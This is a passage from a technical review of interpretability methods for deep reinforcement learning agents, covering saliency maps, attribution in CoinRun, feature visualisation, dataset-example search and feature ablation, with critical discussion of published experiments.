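Here $I$ is the current frame, $B(I)$ is a blurred copy, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is a soft spot with a standard deviation of five pixels, so the frame changes only around the chosen point. The saliency of that point is

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\|u(I) - u(I')\|^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

for the policy and the value respectively, where $u$ lists the scores that the softmax turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues calculated this for every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80×80 frames, that means 256 blurred versions of each frame, whereas the gradient needs one backward pass.

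They tested the method on agents when they already knew what the agents relied on. Using frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, they trained networks to imitate an expert agent and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random hints. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. This is good evidence that blurring can detect a strong dependence on a small, isolated part of the screen.

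The maps also helped people without expertise. Of 31 students who watched two Breakout agents, 36% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. That rose to 58% after they saw the maps.

Other interpretations of the maps are less certain. While the ball approached in Pong, the agent's policy was sensitive to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictable motion and has overfitted to its opponent. But the method blurs only the current frame, and the agent's recurrent layer already carries the ball's position and speed from earlier, unblurred frames. Low saliency on the ball therefore shows only that the current frame adds little information about it.

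The formulas have several other limits. Squaring the difference hides whether the patch raised or lowered the value. Blurring an area of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so empty background always has a saliency near zero, even if a move is safe because that area is empty. The policy map can also mark patches that don't affect the policy. If blurring changes the scores of two actions from 2 and 0 to 3 and 1, $S_\pi$ is 1, but the softmax gives the same probabilities.

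### Value, advantage or action

An image classifier outputs only scores for what the picture shows, so explaining the highest-scoring class is a natural default. But an agent's outputs describe both how good its situation is and what it should do, and the two can depend on different parts of the screen.

Suppose a Seaquest agent has a Q-value of 5 for "up" and 4 for "left", and that blurring two parts of the screen has these effects:

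| Part blurred | Change in Q(up) | Change in Q(left) | Change in value | Change in the lead of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen bar | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Diver marker | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A saliency map of the value would show mainly the oxygen bar. The choice between the two actions depends only on the diver. To explain that choice, the researcher has to differentiate the gap between the Q-values:

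$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_p}\big(Q(o,\text{up}) - Q(o,\text{left})\big) = (w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot \frac{\partial h(o)}{\partial x_p}$$

A map of Q(up) alone would mix the two effects. This matters most for a DQN, which has no separate policy output. For actor-critic agents, Greydanus and colleagues drew a map for each output and found that the most important regions for the actor and the critic were generally very different. In Breakout, for example, the trained critic was sensitive to the upper left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel, while the actor was sensitive to the ball and paddle. Saying that the agent "looks at" the tunnel is therefore incomplete without specifying the output.

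### Dividing the value among hidden units

Hilton and colleagues analysed their CoinRun agent with integrated gradients, a method that divides an output into contributions that add up. They applied it to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. If $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $F$ for the rest of the network, so that $V = F(a)$, the attribution is

$$\text{Attr} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

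The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. Multiplying this average by $a$ gives each activation's attribution. In the earlier example, the gradient of $f$ is 1 over the first third of the way to $x = 3$ and 0 after that. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1, the full effect of the cue. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten evenly spaced points, which would give 0.9 in this example.

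The shares always add up to $V - F(0)$, where $V$ is the value estimate and $F(0)$ is the network's output when every activation in the layer is zero. For this agent, $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value, so an attribution roughly explains why a frame's value estimate is higher or lower than average.

Shares can add up to the correct total without each one being meaningful. If the value is the product of two activations, both equal to 1, each gets a share of 0.5, even though removing either one would lower the value by 1. The shares also depend on the choice of zero as a starting point, and there may be no real screen that sets every activation in the layer to zero.

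### From attributions to coloured objects

The procedure has four steps. The first is to compute the attribution of the value at layer 2b, the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, each the output of one filter applied across the picture. Hilton and colleagues chose it because they found features in the other layers much harder to interpret, so their results don't describe a typical layer.

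Next, the researchers reduced the 32 channels to a few components. They computed attributions for a few thousand widely spaced observations and arranged them in a matrix with one row for each position in each observation. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this matrix by a product $WH$, where neither $W$ nor $H$ has negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a component, defined by its weights on the 32 channels, and $W$ records how strongly each component is present at each position. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

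Factorising the attributions worked better than factorising the activations themselves when extracting only a few components, because attribution gives little weight to a channel that responds strongly to scenery but barely affects the value. Most components were each close to a single channel.

The third step is to label each component with patches of game screens that strongly activate it. In one example with four components, the labels were buzzsaw, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. Finally, each component gets a colour, and the program overlays the colours on the game screen in two pictures, one for positive contributions to the value and one for negative ones. A viewer can step through a whole run and see which objects raise or lower the network's estimate of the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

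These attributions are for the agent's value estimate, so an object that lowers the estimate does not necessarily affect the next action. The same method works for the policy outputs, although Hilton and colleagues focused on the value.

### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

"Understanding RL Vision" searched for errors by looking for steps at which an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. Two of these steps revealed false detections. In one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. The network had apparently mistaken it for a coin.

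In the other case, the value fell from 94% to 85%, again for a single step. The buzzsaw component responded to the agent's character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but most of the drop came from the character. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

The value changes suddenly whether or not the attribution is right. The explanation is less certain because it relies on the labels "coin" and "buzzsaw", which people chose by looking at patches. An easy test would be to paint over the yellow-brown shape and run the frame through the network again. If the value returned to about 95%, the shape would be responsible. Hilton and colleagues did check the buzzsaw component more generally by editing the network's weights.

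### Sparse, oddly signed and outlying attributions

The attributions were very concentrated, one of three properties that Hilton and colleagues consider unusual compared with image classifiers. In one frame, the ten strongest combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels. Because tiny dots are hard to compare by eye, the final display spreads each one over its surroundings. This makes its strength easier to judge but its location less exact.

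Some contributions had an unexpected sign. The buzzsaw component was positive at one position and negative at the one beside it. The researchers' best guess is that when features usually occur together, the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. In their example, the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. The table shows two networks that both produce this 2% rise.

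| In view | Coin +1%, wall +1% | Coin +3%, wall −1% |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2% | +2% |
| Coin only | +1% | +3% |
| Wall only | +1% | −1% |

On ordinary levels, these networks would produce indistinguishable values, and only a scene with one of the objects missing would reveal the difference. But the attribution for the second network would show walls lowering the value. This would accurately describe how the network computes its value, but it would be misleading about what walls mean in the game.

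The strangest attributions came from frames with extreme outputs. When the network mistook the character for a buzzsaw, most components had both large positive and large negative contributions. A significant part of the attribution also fit none of the components, so the display needed an extra "residual" colour. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for the mixed signs, but they suggest that the residual arises because unusual frames have little influence on a factorisation that weights all frames equally. This is a drawback, since rare errors are what one would like to explain.

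### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues examined what researchers inferred from saliency maps of Atari agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence, for a total of 46 claims. All the claims treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims had any further evidence, which for one of them was more saliency maps from other runs.

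Some claims were too vague to test. Atrey and colleagues single out one by Zahavy and colleagues, that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This criticism may be a little harsh, since one could test the claim by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place and checking whether the agent behaves identically. But the original claim doesn't include that prediction, and one can't derive it from a saliency map.

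For their own experiments, they trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games whose internal state researchers can change. Moving an object inside the game alters one fact and still produces a valid screen, whereas blurring pixels produces screens the game could never draw. They repeated each test with gradient maps, blurring maps, and object maps, which are made by masking whole objects.

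In Breakout, the maps were bright around a tunnel in the bricks, and Atrey and colleagues tested whether this meant that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent aimed at tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and kept about the same strength. It became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks or the whole scene didn't preserve the bright area either.

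This rules out a general sensitivity to tunnels. The agent may still aim at the tunnel it usually digs, since the experiment measured how saliency changed and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers changed only the displayed number, by freezing it, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random values. They averaged 50 runs of 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the reward by different amounts, typically because the agent died earlier. The saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play.

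The map correctly indicated that the score matters to this agent, which lends some support to the old worry about score pixels. It did not show how the score matters, since nearly identical maps accompanied very different effects on play. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The main text calls all but one of these four correlations insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Even if they are significant, they are weak, since the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

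In the third experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested their impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. They concluded that there is no such relationship, but their results for blurring maps are less clear-cut. In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient when closer, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction, so distance itself doesn't seem to be the cause.

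Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploring and forming hypotheses, not for explanation. They also recommend stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. This seems right, although evidence from two agents on two games can't show how often such claims fail.

### Comparing maps with those of a random network

A map can look sensible without reflecting anything that the network learned. Blurring changes a picture mostly at edges and small objects, so even the output of a network with random weights will tend to change most when those areas are blurred, and the resulting map may outline the game's characters. A researcher can check for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and recomputing the map for the same frame. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the picture. Replacing the weights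 one layer at a time, starting from the output, would also show which layers the map depends on.

Greydanus and colleagues made a similar comparison by applying networks saved during training, including untrained ones, to frames from games played by fully trained agents. The untrained Breakout agent's map was unfocused, and the tunnel and the ball became prominent only later in training, so their maps evidently do depend on the weights. A numerical comparison, such as the correlation between trained and untrained maps over many frames, would be more convincing than judging by eye.

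The choice of perturbation matters as well. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four approaches on the same kind of agent. One covers patches, another blurs circles, and a third, RISE, applies many random masks to the whole screen. The fourth, SARFA, can use any perturbation and looks for regions relevant to one specific action, which addresses the problem of mixed Q-values. For covered patches, the score of a pixel is

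$$S = 1 - q(I')$$

where $q$ is the network's confidence in the action after the perturbation. Once a program has rescaled the map, this is equivalent to the fall in confidence, $q(I) - q(I')$, because the two differ by the same constant everywhere.

Rescaling also hides the size of the effect. If two frames have the same pattern, their maps look identical even when covering patches lowers the Q-value by 0 to 0.01 in one frame and by 0 to 1 in the other. Maps from different frames therefore need a common scale before their brightness can be compared.

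A fair comparison of attribution methods needs a criterion other than how plausible their maps look. One option is to test them on hint pixels, where the right answer is known. Another is to remove the pixels each method ranks highest and compare how quickly the output falls, although this favours methods that use the same kind of removal as the test.

### Saliency over the course of training

More recent work measures patterns across many saliency maps instead of inspecting single ones. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object's pixels and tracked each object's share during training. "Attention" here means only this share. For each Atari game, they used the same 50 images throughout, so changes in the shares must come from changes in the agent's weights.

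Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and hands it back from layer to layer. In their Atari version, a unit's relevance $R_k$ is divided among the units $j$ below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{i} (a_i w_{ik})^+}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is an activation, $w_{jk}$ a weight, and the superscript replaces negative numbers with zero. If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they get 75%, 25% and nothing. The method therefore ignores anything that holds an output down. Beylier and colleagues repeated their key Atari results with two gradient methods and a perturbation method, which makes it less likely that this choice explains them.

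The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, attribution for all of them at first shifted from the bricks and score towards the ball and paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attribution then rose to about 60% for DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, but stayed near 20% for the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. They trace part of this difference to the replay memory that DQN and QR-DQN use.

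The choice of output may also explain part of the difference. A DQN outputs Q-values, which depend on the bricks because they have to reflect how much reward is left, whereas the actor's outputs only have to rank the actions. Two networks that used the bricks equally for steering could therefore still have different shares of attribution on the bricks.

The behavioural test is therefore more important than the shares. Changing the colour of the bricks made the scores of DQN and QR-DQN fall sharply, at times almost to zero, but barely affected A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is evidence against the agents relying strongly on the score's appearance in Breakout. They may still have used the number, because changing the colour left the digits the same.

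In a second study, the researchers built versions of Pong with two balls. When agents had to choose between the balls, they most often played the one with the larger share of saliency, even after the two swapped colours. Agents that earned nothing for hitting the second ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes played it, so the maps predicted behaviour that the reward didn't encourage.

Their third study, in which a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen, is harder to interpret. The agents relied more on the arm's posture than on vision, and the buttons received a larger share of the attribution in agents trained with moving buttons. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to posture. But relying on posture is a good strategy when the buttons never move, and the agents trained with moving buttons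 performed far worse. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test directly whether it could use vision when it had to.

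## Finding what activates a unit

Hilton and colleagues named their CoinRun components "coin" and "buzzsaw" after looking at patches of the screen that activated them. If such a name is wrong, any explanation that uses it is wrong too. To choose a name, a researcher has to find out which inputs make a unit respond, either by computing an image that the unit responds to strongly or by searching through frames from actual play.

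### Following the gradient to an image

Activation maximisation computes the image. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to suit a fixed set of images. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, this method freezes the weights and adjusts the image instead. The program starts from random noise, calculates how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. If $a_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ for image $x$, the goal is

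$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} \big( a_j(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

where $R$ penalises unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ before the rectifier. Its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is always $w$, so every step adds more of the filter's pattern. With no penalty, each pixel ends at 1 where the weight is positive and at 0 where it is negative. This produces a high-contrast picture of the filter, but a researcher could learn as much by looking at the weights. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the image, and the search can end at a pattern that no real screen contains.

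*Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists the usual remedies. The program can shift, rotate or scale the image between steps, penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or search only among images that a generator produces. Shifting helps because a pattern that activates the unit only at one exact alignment stops doing so when the image moves a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applies the method to many layers of GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs.

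### Synthetic images for Atari games and robot arms

Such and colleagues tried the method on DQN and Rainbow. They started from four frames of noise and mostly used only small random shifts. The first-layer images for both networks looked like edge detectors. In Freeway, a game about crossing lanes of traffic, one of three Rainbow units in the fully connected layer seemed to capture the lanes. In Seaquest, the image for one of Rainbow's output units seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. Neither maximising nor minimising DQN's outputs produced a readable image.

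This comparison doesn't show that Rainbow has the clearer representation. A DQN output is a Q-value, while the Rainbow output represents the probability of a low reward, so the two searches optimised for different quantities. The comparison also used only one run of each algorithm.

For the third convolutional layer in Seaquest, Such and colleagues tuned the penalties by hand to improve the images, then checked some of them against recorded play. One Rainbow unit's image contained objects that blink between frames, and the recording showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking and about to explode from lack of oxygen. Another unit's image was unclear, but in the recording the unit responded most when the submarine neared the surface.

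*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied the method to agents that move a simulated robot arm to a red ball. Agents trained with random colours and textures on everything except the ball had second-layer images that resembled the red ball with a blue-green surround. For one of the two arms, the Fetch, agents trained without this randomisation had many second-layer filters that were simply red. The images for the value and policy outputs were largely uninterpretable.

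The agents' behaviour was consistent with these red filters. With a red cube added to the scene, Fetch agents that trained without randomisation and could also sense their joint positions reached the ball 24% of the time, down from 100%. A blue ball hardly affected them. Randomisation kept the success rate at 96% despite the red cube. Agents trained without randomisation that had only the camera still reached the ball 78% of the time, so not every agent relied on redness alone.

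In the same study, one first-layer filter in an agent for the other arm, the Jaco, gave an almost black image. This suggested the filter was unused, but removing it cut the success rate from 81% to 72%. The researchers conclude that the method can't show how important a filter is. The black image might still have been accurate, because a filter with mostly negative weights responds most strongly to darkness.

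### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

For their CoinRun network, Hilton and colleagues got images comparable to a classifier's only in the first layer. Beyond that, the method produced featureless clouds of colour. They tried many variations:

- They made the random shifts larger and smaller.
- They penalised strong activations in the first layer to discourage extreme colours. This shrank the extreme regions but did not otherwise help.
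- They maximised the match with a reference image's activations, and combinations of channels instead of single ones.
- They retrained the agent with randomly generated drawings of the game's objects.
- They added noise to the images and briefly tried adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to fool it.

None of this noticeably improved the visualisations. Hilton and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on visual shortcuts. Many meaningless images will contain the few pixels the network needs to recognise a coin, and nothing pushes the search towards a whole coin. The new drawings may have failed to help because the network could still solve the game using shortcuts.

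The explanation is plausible but untested. The robot-arm study supports it slightly, since random colours and textures led to more structured filters there. But that network had only two convolutional layers, and the images for its outputs were unreadable with or without randomisation. A better test would keep the architecture fixed and vary how much vision the task requires.

### Searching with a generator

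Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had similar trouble with a DQN. Their images ended up far from any valid game screen, even though they used smoothing, blurring and random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping. They think the features these networks learn are too simple for the method to rebuild a screen from. They therefore searched only among the outputs of a generator that had learned what the game looks like.

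The generator is a type of variational autoencoder. Rupprecht and colleagues trained it on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with 10% random actions. It compresses a frame $o$ into a code with 100 dimensions and decodes this into a reconstruction $\hat o$. To stop it leaving out small objects such as the ball in Pong, they changed the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_p m_p (\hat o_p - o_p)^2 + \eta\, \|q(o) - q(\hat o)\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}$$

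The weight $m_p$ is pixel $p$'s share of the total saliency for the agent's policy, so errors on important pixels add more to the loss. The second term penalises reconstructions that change the agent's outputs $q$, such as its Q-values. The last term keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution, so that a random code decodes to a plausible frame.

To test the generator, the researchers let the agent play while seeing only reconstructions. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

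| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |
| Reconstructions, pixel weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |

The full method preserves the information the agent needs to play Pong and Atlantis. In Q*bert the agent's score falls by half, so the reconstructions must omit or distort something it uses.

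The search then changes the code $x$ instead of the pixels, to minimise

$$E(x) = T\big(q(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

where $g$ decodes the code, $R$ penalises codes far from the Gaussian, and the researcher chooses the target $T$. Setting $T$ to $-Q(\text{left})$ finds frames in which "left" has a high Q-value. To find frames in which even the best action has a low Q-value, $T$ is a soft maximum:

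$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

For Q-values of 5 and 4, $M$ is 4.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 4.99 when $\beta = 5$, so a larger $\beta$ brings $M$ closer to the true maximum. The researchers also searched for frames with a large gap between the best and worst actions.

In Seaquest, maximising the Q-value of each action in turn produced many images with a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action was chosen. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. When it played, it did mostly die of suffocation.

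The conclusion was right, but the images alone don't justify it. A high Q-value for "left" doesn't mean the agent prefers "left" to "up". An agent that keeps suffocating also encounters many frames with little oxygen, so a generator trained on its play may produce such frames for almost any target. Comparing the images with random samples from the same generator would show whether low oxygen was unusually common in them.

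The driving experiment has a similar problem. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated 16 frames with a low expected return. These contained other cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with people. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise the danger, and when they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over. But if the generator learned from the first simulator, as the method implies, its training data contained few or no near-collisions, and it might have been unable to generate one. Showing the agent real frames of a person in front of the car and checking its value estimate would test more directly whether it recognised the danger.

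The generator does more than copy training frames. In the driving simulator, 73% of generated samples differed from the closest training frame in more than 20% of their pixels. But the number of differing pixels can't distinguish a new situation from a familiar one with its objects moved.

In the supplement, the method produced reasonable images for Montezuma's Revenge, although the DQN had learned no meaningful policy for that game. This is the clearest sign that the generator supplies much of the structure, so a recognisable image is not evidence that the agent's own features are recognisable. Comparing the images for different targets, and repeating the search with an untrained agent and the same generator, would be more informative.

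*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and unsigned draft, extends the idea to whole episodes of CoinRun. A second network simulates the game, so gradients can pass through both the simulation and the agent. Most of the agent's hidden units were still difficult to interpret. Directions that combine several units looked more meaningful, but the draft has only a placeholder for what they represent. The simulation also had flaws, such as play resuming after the agent reached the coin.

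### Searching recorded play

Using only real observations is a simpler way to keep the images realistic. Such and colleagues pass recorded observations through the network and note where in each one a chosen filter responds most strongly. They sort the observations by the strength of this peak response and cut out the receptive field, which is the part of the screen that could have affected it.

The filter sizes and strides determine the size of the patch. In a DQN, a first-layer unit depends on 8×8 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on $8 + 3 \times 4 = 20$ pixels in each direction, and a third-layer unit on $20 + 2 \times 8 = 36$. A third-layer patch therefore covers 18% of the 84×84 screen. It can contain several objects, so the patch alone doesn't show which one activates the unit.

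The best-known example is a submarine detector in the third layer of an Ape-X agent that plays Seaquest. Such and colleagues first noticed it in a video of the network's activations, where the brightest spot followed the submarine around the screen. They then used the patch search to confirm that the filter responds most strongly to submarines. The video is more convincing evidence because it shows the filter's response during ordinary play as well as at its peaks. The researchers found no similarly specialised unit in agents trained by evolution strategies or a genetic algorithm.

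The patches that activate a unit can also fit more than one name for it. Such and colleagues label one first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent an oxygen detector, but describe it as detecting blinking objects. Both the submarine and the oxygen meter blink when oxygen runs low. Testing the filter on an object that blinks for another reason would show which name fits better.

Hilton and colleagues used the same approach for CoinRun when the synthetic images failed. They took a few thousand widely spaced observations, grouped the channels of layer 2b into 16 combinations and displayed the patches that activated each combination most. Many combinations were easy to name, such as "coin" or "left edge of box", but others were ambiguous, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

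Some of the ambiguity arises because a feature can detect different things in different parts of the screen. Hilton and colleagues therefore made a second display, which shows at each screen position the patch from the observation that activated the feature most there. For the coin feature, the display was mostly blank on the left, where coins never appear, but it had white squares in the top left corner. This version of CoinRun paints two small squares there, whose shades of grey encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed. White squares mean that the character is moving right at full speed, so the name "coin detector" doesn't cover everything the feature detects.

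### Why the strongest examples can mislead

The patches that activate a unit most strongly may show only a tiny part of what it does. Suppose a unit outputs 10 in 50 frames that show a submarine about to explode, 3 in 40,000 frames that show an enemy, and 0 in the rest. The 20 strongest patches all show the submarine, but enemies account for 99.6% of the unit's total activation. If later layers use this output, they are mostly responding to enemies.

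In a recording of continuous play, the top 20 patches may all come from the same moment, so it helps to space the observations widely, as Hilton and colleagues did. Even varied patches share more than one property. If coins always appear next to a wall, the patches can't show whether the unit responds to the coin, the wall or the two together.

It would help to show patches from several levels of activation, such as the top 1%, the top 10% and the median of the frames in which the unit is active, and to count how often the named object is present at each level. For Atari and CoinRun, a program could do this count using the game's internal state. These suggestions follow from the example and are not standard practice for agents.

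People seem to learn more from photographs than from synthetic images, at least for image classifiers. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw images that strongly activated part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They did well above chance after seeing synthetic images, and even better after seeing photographs. But this task only tests whether people can recognise strong activation, so it doesn't show that they would understand a unit's ordinary activity.

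Recent work on agents describes units by more than the inputs that activate them most strongly. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for a logical formula that matches when a unit is active. It starts with simple concepts, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", scores each formula against the unit's activations, and keeps the best for the next round. Its tests use blackjack and a lunar lander rather than game screens. The search can only find formulas built from its starting concepts, and linear probes have the same limitation.

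Other researchers have stopped analysing single units. A network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, and then no single unit has a clear meaning. To try to separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any moment.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) applies this to an agent that has to work out which bucket each shape belongs in. In one episode, the agent tried to put a triangle in bucket 2, and the feature groups for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active. After the game rejected the move, the agent chose bucket 3, and the groups for "triangle" and "bucket 3" were active. The features therefore follow the agent's choices, but the network has to encode its chosen move somewhere to make it. The display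 also shows only the strongest feature in each group, not how consistently the others respond.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues also asked why some features are readable and others are not. They found clear features only in the layer of their CoinRun network that detects objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects from level to level. By contrast, the game has few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers seemed to contain hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects.

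This led them to what they call the diversity hypothesis. It predicts that a network will usually develop readable features for one level of abstraction, such as objects, if its training was varied enough at that level, and only if it was. The "only if" part rests on the idea that an agent trained with little variety can memorise what it sees, and so doesn't need general features. They expect the "if" part to hold very often in practice, but not always, because variety won't produce a feature that is irrelevant to the task.

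To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent, without being told how many levels it had been trained on. They judged whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its contribution to the value made sense. Each average in the last column is calculated from the four published ratings for that number of levels.

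| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable, range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Both measures rose overall, but between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels improved by about 11 percentage points while the features became no easier to interpret. Most of the rise in interpretability came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels.

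The ratings are also very noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other only 9%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was incomplete. An agent trained on few levels can memorise how long each one takes, and raters could recognise this from the smooth rise in its value estimate. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the result. They call the data "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

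Part of the link between interpretability and generalisation is built into the rating criteria. The researchers marked a feature down if background objects affected its value, since the background should be irrelevant. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels may use a particular background object to tell how far it has got. A feature that tracks this object could be consistent and easy to describe, yet still get a low rating.

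The experiment also varied only the number of levels and examined only one layer, so it didn't test whether diversity at one level of abstraction produces readable features at that level. The attempt with randomly generated drawings came closest to testing this, but it didn't improve the synthetic images. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a lack of visual variety may make features harder to read in every layer, and that diversity may need to be judged by what the task requires.

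Six years later, there seems to be no published replication. Pandev's 2025 study compares CoinRun agents by learning algorithm, not by the variety of levels they trained on. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems from around the start of 2023, names the CoinRun study as one of the two main attempts to reverse-engineer such agents. It suggests using the study's techniques to predict when an agent will pursue the wrong goal in a changed version of the game, but doesn't propose repeating the diversity test.

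A replication wouldn't require much new training, because Hilton and colleagues released the agents for each number of levels and agents for all 16 Procgen games. Researchers could show new raters the patches without the value curves, which reveal how many levels an agent trained on. They could also use a program to measure how well each feature predicts the presence of coins, enemies and background objects. This would distinguish features that are hard to describe from those that respond to the wrong thing.

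## Testing whether the agent uses a feature

A unit can respond reliably to buzzsaws even if the agent doesn't use it to avoid them. To test whether the agent uses a feature, researchers change the feature, leave the rest of the network alone and observe how the agent behaves. Removing the feature tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and inserting it tests whether it can produce the behaviour.

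### Blinding the CoinRun agent

Hilton and colleagues removed features from their CoinRun network by editing its weights. Each feature is a direction $v$ in the 32-channel activation space of layer 2b, and the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the part of an activation vector that lies along $v$. With two channels and $v = (1,1)$, for example, it turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. The filters of the next convolutional layer cover 5×5 positions, with a 32×32 table of weights at each. The researchers multiplied all 25 tables by $P$, so that the layer ignores anything along $v$. Since most of the directions were close to a single channel, this was nearly the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

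They blinded one copy of the network to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. Each copy played 10,000 levels, and the table shows the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure. In the last row, the original network plays a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
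| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit serves as a control for the other. Removing the enemy feature left buzzsaw failures unchanged, so damage to this layer doesn't by itself make the agent run into buzzsaws. The one side effect was that failures from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, and Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can change direction. These results are good evidence that the names "buzzsaw" and "enemy moving left" describe what the agent uses these features for. The edits also show that the features affect the policy, whereas the attributions concerned only the value.

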